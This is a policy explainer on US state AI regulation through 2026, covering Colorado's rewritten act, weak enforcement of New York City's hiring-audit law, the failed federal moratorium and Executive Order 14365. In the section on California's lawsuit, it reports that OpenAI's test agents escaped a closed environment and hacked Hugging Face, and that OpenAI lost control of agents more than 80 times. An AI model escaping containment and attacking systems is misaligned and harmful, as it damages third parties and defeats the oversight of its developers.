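Brennen wrote in July 2026 that the year had seen "the near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection", citing the Colorado rewrite as his main example. This describes well what legislators were willing to enact. Colorado dropped its duty, which had been the broadest, Texas had narrowed its version a year earlier, and none of the broad bills that MultiState tracked in 2025 became law.

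"Collapse" is a less apt description of what happened to people's actual protection. Colorado's duty had never been tested, so its repeal removed a potential protection. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to decisions that companies make with software. Duties to prevent bias can also survive in narrower bills. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 503, which would require developers of software that advises clinicians to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce foreseeable biased impacts. This requirement is close to Colorado's old duty of care but covers only one kind of medical software. Tobey and colleagues reported in mid-September that the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

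Legislators have had less success with outright limits on how companies use automated decisions. Weeks after signing SB 26-189, Polis vetoed a bill to restrict the use of AI and personal data to set prices and wages. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) quotes his objection that it would "capture innocuous uses of technology". The bill had passed the Senate by only 19 to 15, according to Colorado Politics' *AI's rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026).

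On balance, Colorado's new law provides less oversight of automated systems than the 2024 act would have, but it preserves much of the oversight of single decisions. A person who loses a job or a loan keeps most of the rights that the 2024 act promised, though the required explanation is weaker and human review is better defined. The attorney general loses much more, because companies no longer have to report discrimination or keep assessments showing whether they looked for it. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and individuals see only their own, so the new rights can't replace the information the regulator lost.

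The European Union has delayed its comparable rules but so far has not abandoned them. Its AI Act places duties on providers and users of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. In July 2026 a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others. Colorado also postponed its act at first, but it then retreated further, and companies there no longer have a deadline for complying with risk-management rules.

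## Are AI laws enforced once they are passed?

Many AI laws have yet to take effect, and officials do not always enforce those that have. In the best-studied example, New York City barely enforced its law on hiring software in the first two years. The largest state cases against an AI company rest mainly on consumer-protection laws, which apply to any business.

### From a statute to a penalty

After a law is enacted, several things have to happen before it changes what a company does. The law has to take effect. An agency may have to write rules on details the legislature left open, and it needs staff who can investigate. Someone has to notice a possible violation, often through a public complaint, and an official or a plaintiff has to prove it before the company pays a penalty.

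Many AI laws have not yet taken effect. New York's and Illinois's frontier-model laws, along with Colorado's rewritten act on automated decisions, all start in January 2027, so nobody could enforce them in 2026. Compliance dates for the AI laws California enacted by 2025 run from January 2026 through 2028, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. A law can also take effect before all its duties begin. Connecticut's employment sections took effect in October 2026, but the framework for hiring tools, including the notices employers owe applicants, starts on October 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

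An Illinois law on AI in employment took effect on January 1, 2026, before the state had finished the rules on notifying employees. Under the law, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating, or if it fails to tell employees that it uses AI in decisions about them. Legislators left the timing and content of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. The department's draft rules would require employers to identify the tool, the decisions it affects and the kinds of personal data it processes, and to keep records for four years. In June 2026 the rules were still a draft, and the department had postponed its hearing on them.

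Most of the laws covered so far leave enforcement to the state, though a few chatbot laws allow private suits. Employment laws give individuals a larger role. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) reviews protections in five states and New York City and finds that many let workers go to court or file a complaint with an agency.

Private lawsuits matter most where the state has few investigators, as in Colorado. Private plaintiffs can pursue cases that officials have no time for, but they can also bring weak claims that companies must spend money to defeat.

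### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by race and sex. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city enacted the law in late 2021, but its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection postponed enforcement twice while writing the rules, until July 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and job seekers cannot sue under the law.

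*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure compliance. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 employers with posted audits and 13 with posted notices, including 11 with both. Some employers had no openings in the city at the time, but the rates were similar among the 267 that did, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

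A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its use counts. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit violated the law or fell outside it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York City, an effect of the law that would not show up in a count of posted audits.

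The audits that employers did post looked favorable. Auditors report an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects members of different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb used by federal discrimination regulators, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a tool may need investigation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

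Employers have a reason to withhold bad audit results. Local Law 144 does not ban biased tools, but a low ratio could become evidence in a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. City fines for one violation lasting a full year would total at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more. The posted audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The study covers the law's first months and has a narrow sample. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, usually for professional jobs. The students did not apply, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

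### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, 75 percent never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

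The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. Because all 32 companies had already posted audits, even a careful review would have missed the most serious violations, those by employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

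The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources kept it mainly to answering complaints. It may have lacked resources, but its lack of evidence meant little because most test complaints did not reach it. Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways to find violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors identified. *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking the power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

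The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department's record settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash in September 2026, enforced the city's delivery worker laws, not Local Law 144. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also proposed the POWER Act, which would let individuals and nonprofits sue over unfair, deceptive or otherwise unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the act might let job applicants enforce the hiring law themselves.

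### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. Florida had filed a similar lawsuit in June 2026. Before that, in December 2025, 42 attorneys general had sent AI companies a warning letter, which ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes.

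The main claim in the suits is that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive business practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the theories behind them. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety and human oversight, and concealed design features that make users dependent on the chatbot. It also alleges that the company released an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, gave unlicensed medical and legal advice, and failed to secure the environments where it tests its models.

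Some states added claims under laws on privacy or children's use of online services. Arkansas cites its online privacy law for children and teenagers, and Montana cites its consumer privacy law. Nebraska cites its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. These laws cover online services or personal data generally, so a tracker of AI laws might not list them. Idaho and Iowa had enacted chatbot laws earlier in 2026, but news accounts describe their suits as consumer-protection cases. One advantage of a general law is that it already applied when the alleged harm occurred, whereas a new statute usually covers only later conduct.

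The attorneys general want penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and some want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors. They also want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would go further than the frontier-model laws of California and New York, which don't authorize anyone to stop a model. It would also be hard to win, because a judge could find that misleading advertising justifies correcting the advertising but not restricting research.

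OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* The allegations remain unproven.

### California's suit and its frontier-model law

California sued OpenAI a month later, on November 16, over a different kind of harm. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The lawsuit was the first by a state over such attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as IBTimes UK's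 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports.

SB 53, California's frontier-model law, had been in force since January, but the two claims that IBTimes UK describes are based on general law. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. A breach of SB 53 could form part of the first claim as an unlawful practice, but news accounts mention no separate claim under SB 53 and, as of early December 2026, no fine under it.

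The choice of law affects what a court can order. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, compared with the $2,500 Bonta is seeking, but most of its duties concern publishing and reporting information. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely and give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

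It is also early to judge the newer statutes. SB 53 and Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act both took effect in January 2026, so officials have had less than a year to build cases under them. California's laws on children's chatbots and chatbot-enabled toys, both signed in 2026, were not yet in effect when Bonta served his subpoena. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was ready to enforce them once they took effect.

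General laws can also allow private groups to sue when an AI statute does not. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, although SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue. The nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing their AI further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

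These cases could increase oversight without adding to any count of AI laws. Bonta's subpoena demanded internal information from OpenAI, and a court order could give the state lasting power to check how the company tests its models. By contrast, Local Law 144 counts as an AI law, but the city's review of 32 companies found a single violation. A tracker that recorded investigations, lawsuits and penalties beside each law would show both situations.

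Consumer-protection suits are still a poor substitute for regular supervision, because they usually begin after something has gone wrong and do not require every developer to report incidents or undergo audits. But the two kinds of law can reinforce each other. For example, a prosecutor could use the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53 to help show that a company misled the public about its practices.

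## Why did Congress reject a ban on state AI laws in 2025?

Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and both attempts failed largely because members of their own party objected. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. In December, House leaders gave up a plan to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill.

### The House's ten-year ban

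On May 22, 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package, by 215 votes to 214, according to the IAPP. One section would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to the text reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). States could still have passed such laws, but not enforced them until 2035.

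Besides chatbots, the ban covered automated decision systems, defined as any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. An ordinary credit-scoring formula could have qualified. The law firm Goodwin expected the ban to displace existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, along with more than 1,000 pending bills if they passed (*House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, 2025).

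The proposed ban had three main exceptions. States could enforce laws whose primary purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption. They could enforce general laws that treated AI the same as other technology with a comparable function. They could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, an exception the House added shortly before the vote.

The text joined the second exception to the first with "and", so a literal reading exempted a general consumer-protection law only if its primary purpose was to promote AI. That can't have been the intention, and a state could have argued that a general law does not "regulate" AI at all. The Senate's final compromise replaced the "and" with "or".

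The criminal exception would have saved many deepfake laws, which mostly punish individuals. It would have protected fewer oversight duties, because states usually enforce them with civil fines. Colorado's 2024 act, New York City's audit rule for hiring software, and the frontier-model law that California enacted four months later would all have become unenforceable. A count of surviving laws would therefore have understated the loss of oversight.

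### Why it was in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, so Republicans could pass one without Democratic votes. Trump's tax package was also a priority for Republicans, and party leaders hoped to finish it by July 4.

Reconciliation makes a bill easier to pass but limits what it can contain. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not affect the budget, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to a policy aim. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A ban on enforcing state AI laws has little to do with federal spending. Republican Senator John Cornyn told reporters in May that the ban sounded like "a policy change" and was unlikely to survive, according to MarketBeat.

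Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tried to satisfy the Byrd Rule by making the ban a condition of federal funding. His June 5 draft added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for extending internet service. To be eligible, a state had to pause its AI regulations, Roll Call (2025) reported. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, thought this draft looked too much like a freestanding prohibition to comply with the rule. Later that month, Cruz tied the condition more closely to the funding, and the revised text called the ban a "temporary pause". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, ruled that a narrower version could stay in the bill, according to News From The States.

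Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, then disagreed over how much money was at stake. Cruz called the $500 million program optional in the Senate Commerce Committee's release, *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. Cantwell and other Democrats insisted that states could lose their share of the whole $42.5 billion, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

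The last draft, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), partly supports each of them. It attached the pause only to the new $500 million, so a state that declined it could have kept both its AI laws and its existing BEAD broadband grant. But if a state took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, federal officials could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase that is not limited to the new money. Accepting the new money would have been a considerable risk, because the fund would have averaged less than $10 million a state after a $25 million set-aside, while BEAD grants averaged hundreds of millions.

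A budget bill therefore could not create the uniform national rule that supporters wanted. California could have declined the money and kept regulating companies that sell nationwide. If Cruz's reading of the bill was right, the money was too little to persuade a large state to give up its laws. Cantwell's reading implied much stronger pressure on states, but also a threat to internet service in rural states whose Republican senators' votes Cruz needed.

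Reconciliation also made it difficult to replace the state laws with federal rules. Federal safety standards or a federal duty to report incidents would also have been policy provisions, and so would have met the same objection under the Byrd Rule. The House's direct ban invited a further challenge under the rule that Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. The funding condition reduced that risk because states could refuse the grant.

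### Opposition from Republican states

Republicans in the states gave their senators reasons to oppose the ban. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a majority of Republican governors in a letter opposing it. State legislators from both parties signed another letter in early June. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, wanted states to remain a check on companies he described as possibly "the most powerful corporations in human history", in a statement included in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

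The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, objected too, although nearly all House Republicans had just voted for the package containing the ban. In a memo quoted by Sen. Blunt Rochester's office, the caucus told Republican senators that Congress was still investigating AI and did not fully understand what a ten-year ban would mean. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents in the Senate valued their own states' AI rules and disliked the threat to popular internet grants.

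Outside government, the opponents included child-safety groups, labor unions, writers, and parents whose children had died. The supporters were mostly technology companies and advocates of lighter regulation. TechNet, a technology trade group, backed the later compromise, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Cruz told the Senate that Trump also backed it and had called it "a terrific agreement".

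### The five-year compromise

Cruz could lose only three Republicans. An amendment fails on a tie, so he needed 50 senators to defeat a motion to remove his provision, and all 47 Democrats and allied independents were against him. Republican Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the motion. Marsha Blackburn, another Republican critic, represented Tennessee, which had passed the ELVIS Act to protect recording artists from AI imitations of their voices.

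On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the pause from ten years to five. It would still let states enforce certain general laws, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but only if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

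That condition might have undone the exceptions. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, Arnold and Bullock (2025) noted that a comma between the list of laws and the condition suggested that the condition applied to the whole list, not just to the last item, judge-made common law. Since the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, a court could easily find that it burdened them disproportionately. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the amendment would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. They also expected lawsuits, because a company facing enforcement could argue in court that the state's law did not qualify.

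*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, was more favorable to the text. It argued that states would keep their general laws on civil rights, unfair business practices and product recalls, and that the compromise only added examples to an existing exception. This describes the list fairly, but the burden test was new. The previous draft exempted general laws whether or not their burden was disproportionate.

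The text also left out the House's exception for criminal penalties. A state that took the money might have had to stop prosecuting people under some of its deepfake laws, unless a court treated those laws as general laws.

| Version | Length | Who would have been bound | Main exceptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | Every state and local government | Laws promoting AI; general laws; criminal penalties | Passed the House |
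| Senate text, late June | 10 years | States that took part of a new $500 million fund | Laws promoting AI; general laws | Struck, 99–1 |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | States that took part of a new $500 million fund | Laws promoting AI; general laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI | Withdrawn June 30 |

Opponents attacked the compromise within a day. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes a coalition of more than 130 organizations objecting that states would have to prove their child-safety laws passed the burden test. The consumer group Public Citizen called the exceptions "meaningless" for the same reason.

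Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night. She told the Senate that there were "problems with the language" and that Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology. She cited its failure to pass online privacy legislation and two bills on AI imitations and creative work, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act. She said states had acted in the meantime. Cruz blamed "outside interests", including China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, and withdrew the compromise.

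That left Blackburn's other amendment, written with Cantwell, which said only "Strike section 40012". The Senate adopted it early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the provision, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The amendment also removed the $500 million. The ban that the Senate struck would have lasted ten years, because Cruz had withdrawn the amendment that would have shortened it, although Communications Daily describes the final version as a five-year ban. Trump signed the budget bill without the ban on July 4.

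### What the 99–1 vote measures

The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. By the time senators voted, Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and no longer had the votes to save the original. He proposed removing the provision by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions, because many colleagues would "prefer not to vote on this matter". In the roll call that followed, he voted to strike his own provision, and any Republican who favored the ban could do the same without changing the result.

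Cruz claimed that the compromise "would have passed easily" a few hours earlier. No one can check his claim because the Senate never voted on the compromise, but given the arithmetic, Blackburn's support could plausibly have been enough. Close to half the Senate may have supported a five-year ban. The House vote is no better a measure of support, because members were voting on the entire tax package.

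Several senators who voted to strike the ban wanted a national law. In her statement that day, Sen. Marsha Blackburn opposed blocking the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, which implies she would accept preemption once federal protections existed. A later AI bill from her office includes a preemption section. Cantwell hoped the vote would let senators work together on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

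The vote is better evidence about this particular deal, under which states would give up their laws for a modest grant, with no federal rules to replace them. Republicans had publicly opposed the deal before the vote, in the governors' letter and the Freedom Caucus memo, and their opposition explains the ban's failure better than the final margin does.

### The defense bill

Republican leaders returned to the idea in November 2025. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding a ban on state AI regulation to the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" to replace a patchwork of 50 state systems, as FeedBagel's *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill* reported.

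Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the defense bill attracts unrelated proposals because it is one of the few bills Congress regards as essential every year. Members who dislike an added provision may accept it to avoid voting against the military. The Byrd Rule does not apply to the defense bill, so the leaders could have paired the ban with federal standards. But unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill can be filibustered, so they needed Democratic votes.

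They did not get them, and Republicans were still divided. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported fierce opposition from Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors. In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that fought the measure, described a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers.

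On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that leaders were looking at other places. The White House had pressed hard to include it, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). Trump had already turned to an executive order by the time he signed the defense bill on December 18. The bill contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up military use of the technology, but no ban on state laws.

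Adding the ban to the defense bill would have given opponents good grounds to object to the process, since committees would not have had to examine the ban's wording in public. The summer's dispute over a single comma shows why such review matters. Democrats also had little reason to give up state laws without federal protections in return, and Republican governors still wanted to enforce their own states' laws.

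### The case for one national rule

A company can train one AI model and offer it in every state on the same day, but it may have to comply with different definitions, deadlines and reporting forms in each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be difficult, as Brown and O'Brien reported. The burden is heaviest for small companies. A large developer can spread the cost of a legal department over billions of dollars in revenue, while a startup may have to hire outside lawyers before it has any customers.

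The evidence on cost is thin. One estimate, by Will Rinehart, is that a California rule on automated decisions would cost each business about $20,000 in the first year. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that generally favors less regulation, cited it in the debate over Colorado's act. The estimate measures the cost of one rule, while the argument against a patchwork of state laws depends on the extra cost of differences between rules. If ten states adopted the same $20,000 requirement, a company might reuse most of its paperwork and pay little more than $20,000. If each state demanded a different assessment, the total could approach $200,000. A single federal law with the same requirement would avoid that extra cost, but the company would still pay the initial $20,000.

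Another argument for uniformity is democratic. When building a separate product for each state is impractical, companies tend to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. People in Texas or Ohio then use products shaped by California's legislature, which they did not elect. Cruz put this in partisan terms, warning that left-wing groups wanted "blue State regulations to mandate woke AI". A Democrat could make the same complaint about a Texas law that changed a product used in California.

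Competition with China is another reason for the federal government to act. Trump argued that China would easily catch up if the states kept their separate systems. If AI gives a country a lasting military or economic advantage, delay harms every state, and a state legislature concerned with its own residents may give that harm too little weight. Defense and foreign policy are federal responsibilities for similar reasons.

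The national-security argument for preemption applies best to laws that could slow the development of the most capable models. The moratorium was much broader and would also have blocked rules on insurers' denials of care, landlords' pricing software and children's chatbots. Those rules have little effect on whether an American or a Chinese company trains the better model. Even among the 28 laws from 2025 that MultiState found to place specific duties on private companies, most concerned a particular industry or use. The argument would support a narrower law on frontier models.

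### The case against the moratorium

Opponents answered that states were filling a gap left by Congress. Its members had introduced scores of AI bills by May 2025, but few had made meaningful progress, according to MarketBeat. The exception was a bill that increased penalties for distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A state legislature can also correct a mistake sooner than Congress can, as Colorado did when it rewrote its act before the main duties took effect.

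State laws differ more often than they conflict. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. Similarly, a chatbot that reminds children every hour that it is software also complies with a law that requires a reminder every three hours. Two laws would conflict if, for example, one required a company to keep proof of a user's age and the other required it to delete that proof. States have also copied one another's laws on frontier models and chatbots, which reduces the differences.

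But the complaint about California is still partly right, because if companies can avoid conflicts by obeying the strictest rule, the strictest state sets policy for the others. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule. A national company can publish one safety framework at little extra cost, and people in other states can read it too. But if a state banned a product feature, people elsewhere could lose something their own legislators had chosen to allow. Congress could preempt product bans and leave disclosure rules alone, but the moratorium did not distinguish between them.

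The strongest objection in 2025 was that the ban would have blocked state laws without putting a federal law in their place. Supporters could reply that premature rules can do harm, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a better law with more evidence. But a pause might just as easily have reduced the pressure on Congress to write one. Companies have a reason to bargain over federal legislation while state laws cost them money, and a ten-year ban would have given them most of what they wanted before any bargaining began.

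R Street was right that general laws would still have protected people under the compromise, at least where they passed the burden test. For example, an attorney general could have sued a company for deceiving its customers. But duties to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to an audit come mostly from AI-specific laws, which the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing.

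## What has the executive branch done against state AI laws?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on putting a ban on state AI laws in the defense bill. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, look for grounds to preempt them, and withhold grants from some states. A year later, agencies had carried out only part of it. The Justice Department had set up a task force and supported a lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had proposed a policy statement. The Commerce Department appeared not to have published its list of "onerous" state laws, on which several other steps depend. There were no reports of a state losing federal money because of an AI law.

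### What the order tells agencies to do

Trump's executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes three complaints about state laws. The first is that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups. The second is that some laws push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. The order's example is Colorado's 2024 act, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results". The third is that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. The order declares a national policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" framework, and tells agencies to measure state laws against that policy.

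Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying onerous state laws. At a minimum, the department must list laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The disclosure criterion matters more for oversight because California's and New York's frontier-model laws rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

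Section 5 covers grants, and sections 6 and 7 assign tasks to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the FTC. Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. This led to a legislative framework in March 2026. The advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. They could exempt other subjects too.

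The exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation. The order does not stop the Commerce Department from listing a child-safety law as onerous or the task force from suing over one.

An executive order can't displace state law by itself or expand an agency's authority. Trump could order the FCC and the FTC to consider preemption, but the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that a federal agency can preempt state law only when it acts within authority that Congress has given it.

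### The task force and the Commerce list

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). By March it had filed no lawsuits, partly because, under the order, Commerce was expected to first identify laws for it to challenge. The task force did not have to wait for Commerce, since section 3 lets it challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. In April the Justice Department supported xAI's suit against Colorado.

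At the joint request of the parties in that case, a federal court barred Colorado's attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. The court may therefore determine when the attorney general can begin enforcing the state's rewritten act, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

The Commerce Department appears to have missed its March 11 deadline for evaluating state AI laws by many months. Shapiro (2026), in *Department Of Commerce Report On State Artificial Intelligence Laws*, still called the evaluation forthcoming on March 13. She wrote that the review was focusing on algorithmic discrimination, transparency about generative AI and its training data, political deepfakes, and reporting or governance duties for developers. In September, trade reporters were still waiting for the administration to specify which states had onerous laws,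 and no published list had surfaced by early December.

The order names only Colorado's act, but Mondaq noted that the list could also include California's SB 53, a California law on disclosing training data, New York's RAISE Act and many narrower laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring. Until Commerce publishes the list, a legislature can't tell whether a bill would put the state's funding at risk. The delay also makes the funding condition harder to challenge in court, because a state that has not yet lost money has a weaker claim of injury.

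### The condition on broadband grants

The order's largest threat is to withhold money from BEAD, the broadband grant program to which Senator Cruz had tied his moratorium. In 2025 the Trump administration rewrote the program's rules to lower construction costs, which left about $21 billion unspent. States had expected to use this remainder, known as non-deployment funds, for purposes such as digital-skills training, telehealth and technical help for small businesses. Section 5 requires the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

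The remainder is 42 times the $500 million offered in Cruz's final text and averages about $375 million for each of the program's 56 states and territories. Michigan has more than half a billion dollars at stake, according to KMUW's *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (2026). New Hampshire has nearly $200 million left, more than ten times what it received for construction.

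NTIA was also supposed to publish the condition by March 11. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect guidance within about two months. In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that it would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The agency's September 3 notice covered only a new round of construction bids for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that NTIA left other uses of the money, and the names of any ineligible states, to later guidance. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported the next day that states would have to keep waiting.

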